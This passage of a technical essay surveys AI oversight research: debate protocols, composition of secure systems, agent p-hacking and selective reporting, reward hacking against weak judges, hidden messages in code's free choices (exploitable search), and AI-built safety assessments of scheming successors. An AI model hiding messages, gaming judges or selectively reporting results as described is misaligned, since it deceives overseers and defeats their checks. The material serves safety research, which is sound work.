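Doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) is for arguments short enough to write out. The prover writes a complete transcript in steps that a person could judge. The critic reads all of it and names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find an error by going through the steps one by one, because it can predict a person's verdict on each.

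For a transcript of *T* steps, the honest side needs computation roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, which answers the main objection to the original theorem. For the two-point gain in image classification, the prover would record every choice in the study, and the critic might point to the decision to leave out 45 of the 50 pairs of classifiers.

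People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude any with clear flaws. For each study, it estimates the probability that a person would see such a flaw. If the estimate is 75% and the critic objects, human raters look at that study. The model wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

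Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long transcript. The theorem therefore assumes a limit *K*, such that if no judgement's probability shifts by more than *δ*, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *Kδ*. *K* can be as large as *T* when the result depends on every step. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so for a million steps the protocol saves human effort only if *K* is well below 1,000. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published version are large enough to require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

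The bigger problem is the length of the transcript. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question in a few steps, but ones no person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the case where a justification in steps small enough for a person to judge would be about as long as the model's entire training data. Writing the transcript in the model's own larger steps and expanding only the one the critic names would shorten it, but the critic can again be left looking for a flaw it can't find. This is because a prover can give answers of which exactly one is wrong, without either side knowing which.

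### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, no longer requires the second system to locate the error. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an *estimator*, which only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate has *d* levels and a fixed number *ρ*, explained below, that sets the size of the rewards:

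1. **Opening.** The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability of "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. **Splitting.** The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. **Consistency check.** The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random, and the combination rule turns it into a verdict on the claim. On average, the prover gains if the new probabilities imply a different probability for the claim than the estimator gave before, and the prover correctly said in which direction it was wrong. If the prover named the wrong direction, it loses.
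4. **Recursion.** The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to the splitting stage with rewards *ρ* times larger.
5. **Human verdict.** At the lowest level, a person judges one small claim. The prover gains the difference between that verdict and the estimator's probability if it named the right direction, and loses it otherwise.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Suppose the question is whether more than half of 12 studies are sound and show that a drug works. Eight studies meet both conditions, so the right answer is "yes". A person can judge a single study, so the question only needs to be split once. With *ρ* = 4, the maximum reward is 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human verdict.

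Suppose also that the estimator wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 30%, and an honest prover says this is too low. The prover's opening reward averages 0.3/16, or about 0.02. If the estimator is then honest about the studies, its new probabilities imply that "yes" is certain, and the prover gains (1 − 0.3)/4 = 0.175 from the consistency check.

The estimator can avoid that loss by giving the studies probabilities that still imply 30%. But the majority fails only if at least two of the eight good studies fail. For this to have a 70% chance, the eight failure probabilities must add up to at least 1.4, an average of 17.5%. The prover picks a study that the estimator has underrated by at least 17.5 percentage points, a person confirms the study, and the prover again gains at least 0.175. Either way, the estimator loses about 0.19 in total, compared with 1/16 (about 0.06) if it had told the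 truth from the beginning.

### Stability, completeness and soundness

This works because an estimator that is far wrong about the conclusion must also be noticeably wrong about some study. *Stability* is how well a conclusion survives small errors in the claims that support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most *ε* can change the conclusion's probability by at most *ρε*. A smaller *ρ* means a more robust argument.

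Their example is a body of drug research in which two thirds of the studies support the drug. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to fail. The failures are hardest to spot if that quarter is picked at random. Each supporting study then has a 25% chance of failing, while the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 1/0.25 = 4.

The main theorem establishes *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness means that an honest prover earns at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all its subclaims and its decomposition is *ρ*-stable. Soundness means that dishonest provers do worse, because for any prover there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to *P*/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*, where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and *η* is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more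 computation.

The protocol's soundness doesn't require stability, so instability doesn't help a false argument win. However, a prover with a true but unstable argument may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept some wrongful rejections for the sake of safety, since their protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when the decomposition is unstable.

The RSA argument shows how an estimator can win without finding the flaw. The estimator says that RSA-2048 has no chance of being prime and that exactly one of the two claims about its factors is false. Either is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 50% chance of being true. If the prover splits one of them again, the estimator gives each part 75%, then 87.5% at the next level, and so on. These probabilities are consistent with each other, and a prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't say which ones are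 too high. If the prover knows something about where such factors usually lie, the estimator must account for that too.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debate may still go wrong on a particular one. The estimator is tailored to one prover, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating it several times for each update to the prover. In their proof, they construct the estimator by correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could benefit, but the corrections use the true answers. Developers don't have those answers, so they would have to rely on training to find a good enough estimator.

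The bound on the estimator's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about 69 billion for 12, so the theorem is practical only when the argument is split into few subclaims, although a majority vote becomes more informative with more studies.

The 2026 revision also corrected an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed it. The definition of stability originally used *conditional* probabilities (the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others) and now uses *marginal* probabilities (the overall probability of each subclaim).

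The two definitions differ when errors are linked. If exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has a 1% marginal probability of being false. But if the other 99 turn out to be true, the last one is certainly false. The protocol passes only the marginal probability to the next level, so the definition has to cover errors that seem very unlikely in any single subclaim.

### Why a chain of necessary steps gains nothing

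Suppose a claim is true exactly when all *q* of its subclaims are true. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is false, each has only a 1/*q* probability of being false, but the claim is always false. So the stability parameter *ρ* must be at least *q*. It needn't be larger, because if each subclaim has probability *ε* of being false, the probability that at least one is false is at most *qε*.

Now apply this to a transcript of *T* steps that must all be correct. The prover splits it into halves, so *q* = 2 and *ρ* = 2, and it reaches single steps after *d* = log₂ *T* levels. Completeness then guarantees an honest prover a payoff of

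1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ = 1/(2 × 2ᵈ) = 1/(2*T*).

For a million steps, the payoff is about one two-millionth of the largest reward for the human verdict. Splitting the transcript into more parts at each level doesn't help, because with *q* parts the payoff becomes 1/(*qT*).

The prover's payoff is so small because a dishonest estimator can treat a correct proof like an obfuscated one, claiming that one of the million steps is wrong but that it doesn't know which. Its probability for any single step is then off by only one in a million, so correcting it earns the prover almost nothing.

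Telling correct provers from incorrect ones requires a margin *η* smaller than this payoff. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as 1/*η*², so here it grows as *T*². Under doubly-efficient debate, writing out the full transcript and having the critic read it takes only about *T* log *T*. Prover-estimator debate was meant to improve on doubly-efficient debate, but it has a worse bound for purely conjunctive arguments.

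A newer protocol suggests that this limit applies beyond prover-estimator debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes the protocol, a simpler debate for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the decomposition has a stability parameter above an agreed threshold, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the combination rule, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge what is left.

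If the prover lied about the original claim, this process catches it with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. The critic needn't know where the flaw is. For a claim with 12 subclaims, the result depends heavily on how they combine:

| Rule for accepting the claim | Subclaims the prover says are true | Failures that would overturn it | *ρ* | Chance of catching a lie over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
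| All must be true | 12 | 1 | 12 | At least 1 in 1,728 |
| More than half | 7 | 1 | 7 | At least 1 in 343 |
| More than half | 8 | 2 | 4 | At least 1 in 64 |
| More than half | 12 | 6 | 2 | At least 1 in 8 |

Splitting each claim into 12 subclaims over three levels produces 1,728 small claims. In the third row, about 190 debates are enough to catch a lie with 95% probability. In the first row, a single debate does no better than checking one of the 1,728 claims at random. A single debate also does no better than a random check on the million-step transcript, where *ρ* = 2 over 20 levels gives it about a one-in-a-million chance of catching the lie.

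This protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate in that its guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can use far fewer than *ρ*ᵈ judgements, counting the critic's predictions of what a person would say. This limit applies to doubly-efficient debate too, because its critic has to predict a person's judgement of every step, even though a person judges only one.

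If an argument is robust enough, the judge may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols in which a single untrusted prover convinces a judge. They assume that the result stays the same even if a small share *ε* of the human answers are wrong. In one version, assuming the prover can't break standard cryptography, the number of human judgements is proportional to 1/*ε*, however long the calculation is. But if a result depends on every answer, the judge would have to check every one.

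The two-point gain is fragile in this sense. All eight of its steps must hold, so *ρ* is 8. The researchers could make the result more robust by having three teams repeat the whole study and accepting the majority's finding. If all three find a gain, two would have to be wrong to overturn the result, and *ρ* is only 1.5. This helps only if the teams don't share a mistake, such as using an unfair benchmark.

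Mathematical proofs usually can't gain robustness this way, because every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove their mathematical subclaims in a formal language such as Lean and use debate only for the fuzzier evidence. That would leave out long arguments that depend on every step but that nobody can formalise, which may include much of the reasoning behind a complicated research result.

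### Experiments with shorter debates

Recent experiments have tested simpler debates, in which two models argue about a whole answer instead of splitting it over many levels. These experiments provide evidence on whether arguments between AI systems leave the judge better informed, as all of these protocols assume.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found some support for this among people. In experiments with 507 participants, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single model argued for one answer, which could be the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve.

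AI judges benefited less reliably. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Results may also worsen as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but success in every game declined as the overseen system became stronger.

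In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, a copy of it wrote a critique, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. Without the critique, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critique, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critique and training on the correct answers. The steadier accuracy may matter more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

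The critic could also learn to fool the judge. In early runs, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real error. They report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

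## Properties of a process that no single step shows

Debate and the other methods described so far search for a bad step. That makes sense for a computation, where a wrong answer always involves at least one bad step. But in research, and in systems built from many parts, the whole can fail even when every step passes a correct check, so a critic has no bad step to find.

### Outputs that are harmless only apart

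Suppose a system holds a four-bit message, 1011, that it must keep secret. One part of the system draws a random key, 0110, and outputs it. Another part compares the message with the key, writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and outputs 1101. The key is drawn independently of the message, and because every key is equally likely, every result of the comparison is equally likely too, whatever the message is. A checker who sees only one of the outputs therefore learns nothing about the message, but anyone who has both can compare them in the same way and recover 1011.

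In the records of an AI research project, the two outputs might be a random seed in one file and the name of a temporary folder in another. If different people check the two files, each can correctly report that their file reveals nothing.

Whether an output "reveals nothing" about the message depends on what the system would have output if the message had been different, so the transcript of one run isn't enough to tell. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of single runs from *hyperproperties*, which belong to the whole set of runs a system can produce. The rule "never write to the network after reading from a file" concerns single runs, since each run either obeys it or doesn't. Confidentiality is a hyperproperty. So is a limit on the average response time over all runs, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

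Checkers can still test some hyperproperties by ordinary means. If a program uses no randomness, they can run two copies side by side with the same public inputs but different secrets, and confirm that the public outputs match. Clarkson and Schneider proved more generally that if *k* runs are always enough to expose a violation, checking the hyperproperty amounts to checking an ordinary property of *k* copies running together. One of their examples is a system that splits a secret into *k* shares and must never release all of them, even over many runs. A checker has to look at *k* runs at once to catch a violation. If the rule must cover any number of shares, no fixed number of runs is enough.

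Researchers in computer security met a related problem when they tried to build secure systems from secure parts. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes two machines, A and B, that each count the secret messages they send and receive. At some point A sends B a public signal to stop, and each machine then publicly announces whether its count is odd or even. Neither announcement reveals anything by itself, because a machine that has received a secret message may also send one before the signal, so its count could be odd or even whatever it receives.

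If the machines are connected so that each one's secret messages go to the other, every message between them raises both counts by one, so the two announcements should match. If A announces "odd" and B announces "even", at least one secret message must have come from outside, and only one machine counted it. Someone who sees only the public signals has therefore learned something about secret activity. Brackin and colleagues add that designers can combine several systems with small leaks into one with a large leak.

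Daryl McCullough, one of the report's co-authors, had already found a stricter property that still holds after such connections. Roughly, a machine is *restrictive* if secret input never changes anything that affects its later public behaviour. Machine B fails this test because a secret message that arrives just before the stop signal leaves B no time to send another, which changes its announcement. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that connecting restrictive machines always produces a restrictive system. The secret messages that pass between the machines are more secret input, which does not affect any machine's public behaviour. Checkers can then judge one part at a time again, though they have to reject some parts that would be safe alone.

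How the parts connect also matters. McLean found in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that confidentiality properties generally survive when two systems run side by side or when one passes its outputs to the other, but often fail when outputs also flow back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that one such property, noninterference, survives if there is no feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet the condition that existing tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce, yet form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

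Parts can also fit together badly when nothing is secret. Suppose the image collection in the study of the two-point gain contains some photographs twice, under different file names. The checker of step 2 confirms that the images resemble the intended use. The checker of step 3 confirms that the program removes every test image from the training data by file name, as the paper describes. Both are right, but copies of some test images remain in the training data, so a method that memorises its training images better will look more accurate. Requiring that no photograph appears twice solves the problem, as a stricter condition on one part does for McCullough's machines. But someone has to think of this requirement, and nothing in either checker's task suggests it.

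### Twenty analyses and one report

Researchers often see the result of step 6, then go back and change the benchmark, the code or the list of runs. This can make a result meaningless even if every step in the final version is correct.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of a useless method has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they try 20 independent variants of the analysis, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

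Now suppose that the new training method makes no difference at all, and that chance typically moves the measured gain by about one point up or down (a standard deviation of one point). The researchers try different ways of cropping the images, different stopping times and different settings for the rival method, then report the variant with the largest gain:

| Independent variants tried | Chance that at least one is significant | Average gain of the best variant |
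|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 points |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 points |

Twenty tries are enough to produce almost the whole two-point gain. The effect is smaller in a real study because the variants share most of their data, which makes their results correlated, but an AI system can easily try hundreds of variants.

The code for the winning variant is correct, its logs are genuine and the arithmetic is right. The check on step 5, the choice of runs to report, should reveal the problem, but it can't if the list of runs includes only the winning variant. The 5% error rate, like an average response time, describes how the whole procedure would perform over many possible datasets, so nobody can determine it from a single analysis.

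Selection doesn't have to be deliberate. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give the example of an agent that chooses between two analyses. If the first has a p-value of *p*, the agent reports it with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise reports the second. This preference is mild. When there is no real effect, the agent reports the first analysis half the time, but in 9.75% of those cases the p-value is below 0.05, almost twice the stated error rate. Real agents can be much worse. Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding in data without any effects, and the agents reported a significant one 54% to 98% of the time.

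The traditional remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect the data. The p-value then keeps its usual meaning because the data had no influence on the choice of analysis. For the two-point gain, the researchers could fix the code, the rival method and the stopping rule before collecting new test images. Registration is much weaker evidence if the data already exist, because an agent can try 20 analyses in an afternoon and its user can register the one with the best result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration can't protect studies that use language models to produce or label their data. The alternative named in its title is to register the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet.

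Gunsilius and colleagues point out a drawback of preregistration. People use agents for data analysis partly because agents can notice something unexpected and adapt, and a fixed plan prevents this.

A complete log does not remove that freedom, but it restores a weaker guarantee by letting readers correct for the number of analyses. If the log lists 20 variants, a reader can require a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. In the example above, the reported gain would have to be about 2.8 points instead of 1.6. The count must also include ideas the agent dropped without testing after looking at the data, but an agent may correct only for the analyses it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' own corrections failed because the data had already influenced which analyses were on the list.

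Agents don't automatically log every version of an analysis they try. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) uses the term "invisible forking" for AI-assisted analysis in which discarded versions leave no record unless the analyst deliberately keeps one. If the agent is untrusted, the computers it runs on should write the log, since an agent that keeps its own could leave out the failures.

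Reviewers who see only the final report have difficulty noticing selection. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents identical data but opposing beliefs about questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. An AI reviewer still found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports in groups of three, and a majority of the group passed the report in 78% of cases.

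The reviewers hadn't necessarily missed anything, because most of the choices were defensible. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country favoured the conclusion that immigration reduces support, while those that used the number of new arrivals favoured the opposite. Each side's agents tended to choose the measure that favoured their side. Only the logs, with about 100 analyses per agent, showed how the two sides had diverged from nearly identical starting points.

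Miao and colleagues used these logs to define an *m-value*, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. One human team had found an effect of immigration 12 standard errors below zero. If there were no effect and the analysis had been fixed in advance, chance would almost never produce such a result. Its m-value was 0.03, so the result was also unusual among the analyses the team could have chosen. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents generate, and a typical result can still be wrong if most of the analyses share a flaw.

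Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no log. They reset the agent, run it again on many random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose the reported p-value is 0.03. On subsets where the analysis looks at least that good, the agent chooses it 60% of the time, but on the others only 20% of the time. The corrected p-value is

0.03 × 0.6 / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) ≈ 0.085,

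which is no longer significant. Here the checker tests the whole process by repeating it, without reading any of its steps. The method works for any agent whose choices are stable enough as the amount of data grows, but another of its assumptions has the title "Trust your agent". The agent must report accurately which analysis it carried out and whether a rerun chose the same one. Someone who doesn't trust the agent would have to establish both from the code. The correction also doesn't cover a person who sees the results and rewrites the agent's instructions.

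### Understanding that no part has

With a complete log, at least one reader can look at the whole search. Factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into many small tasks, is deliberately designed so that nobody sees the whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes replies by Paul Christiano.

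Yudkowsky borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English sits in a room and follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. Yudkowsky takes this to show how little influence the person has: if one of the answers is an order for food, the person's own taste doesn't affect the order. Similarly, a large group of kind and honest people could carry out the steps of a program without knowing what it does, and their kindness would not affect the result.

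Yudkowsky saw the same danger in Christiano's proposal, in which people each work for a single day and pass questions to one another, with nobody aware of the overall picture. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". People's good intentions can guide only what they understand, so if the bureaucracy as a whole understands something that none of its members do, their intentions don't carry over to it.

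Yudkowsky asked how a group of workers could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each of them starts the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. The method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes, without calculating the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). He chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Either the workers fail to invent the method, or they carry out a procedure they don't understand and can't tell whether anyone is using the method for good or evil.

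Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that systems become harmful because some process inside them selects for harmful behaviour. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them to make them more capable "without doing other problematic optimization", and repeat. He conceded that if the combined agents ended up running a harmful search of their own, the original problem would return. Yudkowsky gave an example in which the combined agents search for whatever the individual agents will approve. He expected a search process much smarter than the individual agents to find ways of manipulating them.

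They still disagreed about whether people can divide difficult thinking into parts without introducing a search of that kind. Christiano suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't easily be divided, but hoped experiments would settle the matter.

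A commenter on the exchange thought the answer might depend on how long each person has. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year. Each might spend a day or two learning what the others had found and the rest of the week adding to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine that none of them understood. The 15 minutes in Ought's thought experiment is much closer to the second case.

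Christiano replied that people would have to divide the knowledge as well as the work. One person might know one condition that a theory must satisfy, and someone else might know another. He accepted that some insights come to a person all at once and can't be divided. A group could replace such an insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, but the search might find a bad proposal that evaluators mistake for a good one. The scheme would then need a secure way to evaluate proposals, and he thought evaluation might be easier to divide than the insight. A theory that makes good predictions for reasons nobody understands might also contain a hidden process with aims of its own. Christiano expected that such a process would have to reason about how to subvert the system, and that a group could detect this if its members could divide the work of understanding that reasoning.

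Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against some uses of decomposition than others. A clerk who checks a computation state by state doesn't need to understand the program, because someone has defined a correct step exactly and proved that correct steps give a correct answer. Checkers could confirm large parts of the two-point gain this way. Nobody has a comparable definition of a research programme that serves good ends, so a checker who judges whether one small task looks harmless may have no basis for judging the programme.

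### Choices that the checks leave open

Even an exact definition of success usually allows many different results. Two image classifiers with 82% accuracy, for example, can get different images wrong. An AI system that had trained many equally accurate classifiers could hand over one that reliably fails to recognise a certain vehicle. The reported accuracy would be true, and every step that led to it could be correct.

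Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. In his example, someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Testing whether the program solves cubes is easy, but establishing that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, is much harder. X is the property people can test, and they want a system designed for X and nothing else. A developer who cares only about X can train directly on the test, while a more careful competitor needs extra methods and loses time.

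Yudkowsky liked the idea of exact imitation in Christiano's approach, because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties. But an imitation that merely looks right to human judges could also have properties they can't detect. Christiano agreed and didn't expect exact imitation to be possible. He hoped instead to combine a smarter overseer, which could access the weaker system's internal reasoning, with methods for finding the situations in which a system would behave worst. He thought both would be hard to achieve, and said that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that his approach was doomed.

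A piece of work's *free parameters* are the choices that checks leave open. Clarkson and Schneider give a minimal example. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. Someone who sees a 1 can't tell whether it came from the secret bit, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about the secret. If the system is replaced with one that always outputs the secret bit, every output is still one that the original could have produced, but each output now reveals the secret.

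*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) studies how an AI system could use free parameters against the people it works for, which it calls the *exploitable search problem*. A system might give sound research advice that consistently omits something the researchers have overlooked. It might also hide messages for later copies of itself in the variable names, comments and spacing of working code. A hundred free yes-or-no choices can carry a hundred hidden bits. The paper focuses on tasks where no single failure is catastrophic, so the danger comes from many small choices that serve the same hidden aim.

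Formally, the system receives a visible reward for each output, and many outputs earn nearly the maximum. The system can choose among these outputs to increase a second, secret reward while barely reducing the first. People can remove some of this freedom by supplying the random seeds themselves or by running all code through a program that standardises its layout. But they often ask an AI for help because they want it to make choices, such as which experiments to run.

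Another solution is to make the system choose at random among equally good outputs. Developers can reward randomness during training, but a model could earn that reward by varying its variable names while keeping the choices that matter fixed. They could instead accept only outputs for which a hash (a scrambling function) returns a string of *k* zeros. This would leave the model no free choices, but finding such an output takes about 2ᵏ attempts, and *k* might have to be in the thousands.

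Pfau and Irving propose a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob:

1. Bob chooses a rule that classes some outputs as "evil" and keeps it hidden from Alice.
2. Alice produces an output for the task.
3. If Bob's rule doesn't class the output as evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and isn't evil by his rule.

Suppose four programs score equally well. If Alice always submits the same one, Bob learns to class it as evil, offers one of the other three and wins every time. If she chooses at random, Bob wins only a quarter of the time by classing one program as evil. Bob can exploit any predictable preference without knowing Alice's secret aim.

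With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose among all high-scoring outputs with equal probability. Pfau and Irving assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, for example the same program without its security flaw. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are good. This would be a terrible guarantee if one bad output could cause a disaster, but it is more useful against a plan that needs many choices to have the same result. If a plan depends on 20 such choices, each with an independent chance of one half, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

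No real player has unlimited computing power, and a perfectly random choice among all good outputs would solve the problem without a game. Pfau and Irving hope the game makes training easier by ignoring choices that don't matter. They suggest limiting Bob to rules that a short written prompt can express. A prompt might pick out code that handles passwords carelessly, but no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would have no reason to randomise the names. The names could then carry hidden messages, since a short prompt can't describe an arbitrary encoding either. The game also fails if Alice and Bob share a harmful aim and cooperate.

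One reader of the proposal also pointed out that Bob could reverse his rules and class good behaviour as evil. A well-behaved Alice would then have to misbehave about half the time to avoid losing, and the reader saw no way to get from "evil half the time" to "almost never". Pfau and Irving's side replied that Bob would prefer narrower rules, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and that a well-behaved Alice could satisfy them without misbehaving. They conceded that the game probably can't keep the total risk low when a single hidden flaw in the code would be disastrous.

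The same reader preferred to penalise a system for output that a capable person would be unlikely to produce when continuing the same work. This pushes the system towards human behaviour instead of randomness, but developers would need a steady supply of people able to do the work. Pfau and Irving were concerned with AI systems that do research beyond what such people can do.

Another objection was that an adviser that hides a known problem is doing worse than it could, so training could reward a rival answer that mentions the problem. That works if people recognise the better answer, but not if the problem is too difficult to explain or the harm builds up over many answers that no single checker sees together.

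The proposal did not include an experiment. When a reader asked how close it was to working, the reply described a test that would be convincing. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with security flaws, then train it further on the game. If the rate of flaws returned to its original level without too much extra training, the game would have removed a harmful habit that the ordinary reward for working code does not remove.

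## From checked findings to a judgement that an AI is safe

Even when every finding about a new AI system has been checked, researchers still have to decide whether to release it, and no single finding is enough to settle that. They need to estimate, from all the evidence, how likely the system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call this estimate an *overall safety assessment*. In May 2026, they argued that AI agents could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

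### Each generation assesses the next

Bowkis and colleagues model a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. Developers build Agent 0 and confirm that it isn't *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on the alignment of a more capable successor, Agent 1. They finish by estimating the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than people. Each assessment must also consider whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to produce the next agent.

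A chain of assessments resembles the induction that makes a computation trustworthy, except that each step is an estimate. If each of ten assessments had an independent 5% chance of passing a scheming agent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%.

Early in the plan, people make most of the difficult judgements. Agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the goals and decide what the results imply. Later, agents propose research directions, invent the measures of success and put together the assessments. People then act more like a funding body that reviews what its grants have produced.

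Bowkis and colleagues ask how researchers could wrongly believe that the plan had succeeded. Either some of the findings contain errors that nobody notices, or the findings are correct and someone combines them badly. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 might be scheming after all and sabotage the work, or researchers might find no way to align the next agent, in which case developers would at least know that they had failed.

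### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm, so researchers instead test its honesty, examine its internal activity, or experiment on weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the system in real use. If people's judgements are systematically wrong, an agent trained on them will learn the same mistakes.

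Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. They gave it up after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct themselves, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

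In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving compared this with research that makes AI more capable. Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw in its capabilities and a 20% chance of one in its alignment. Developers sooner or later notice and fix a capability flaw, because it makes the model weak. But an alignment flaw could let the model take over, and then developers would have no second try.

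Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Besides the errors that survive training for human approval, agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. That mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a reviewer to check.

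Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry. Some of the agents' arguments may eventually depend on concepts that people can't follow. And if an agent designs a flawed measure of alignment, every later project that tries to improve scores on that measure inherits the flaw. Bowkis and colleagues present these problems as reasons for concern and don't measure how often reviewers miss each kind of error.

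### Ten favourable studies and one shared assumption

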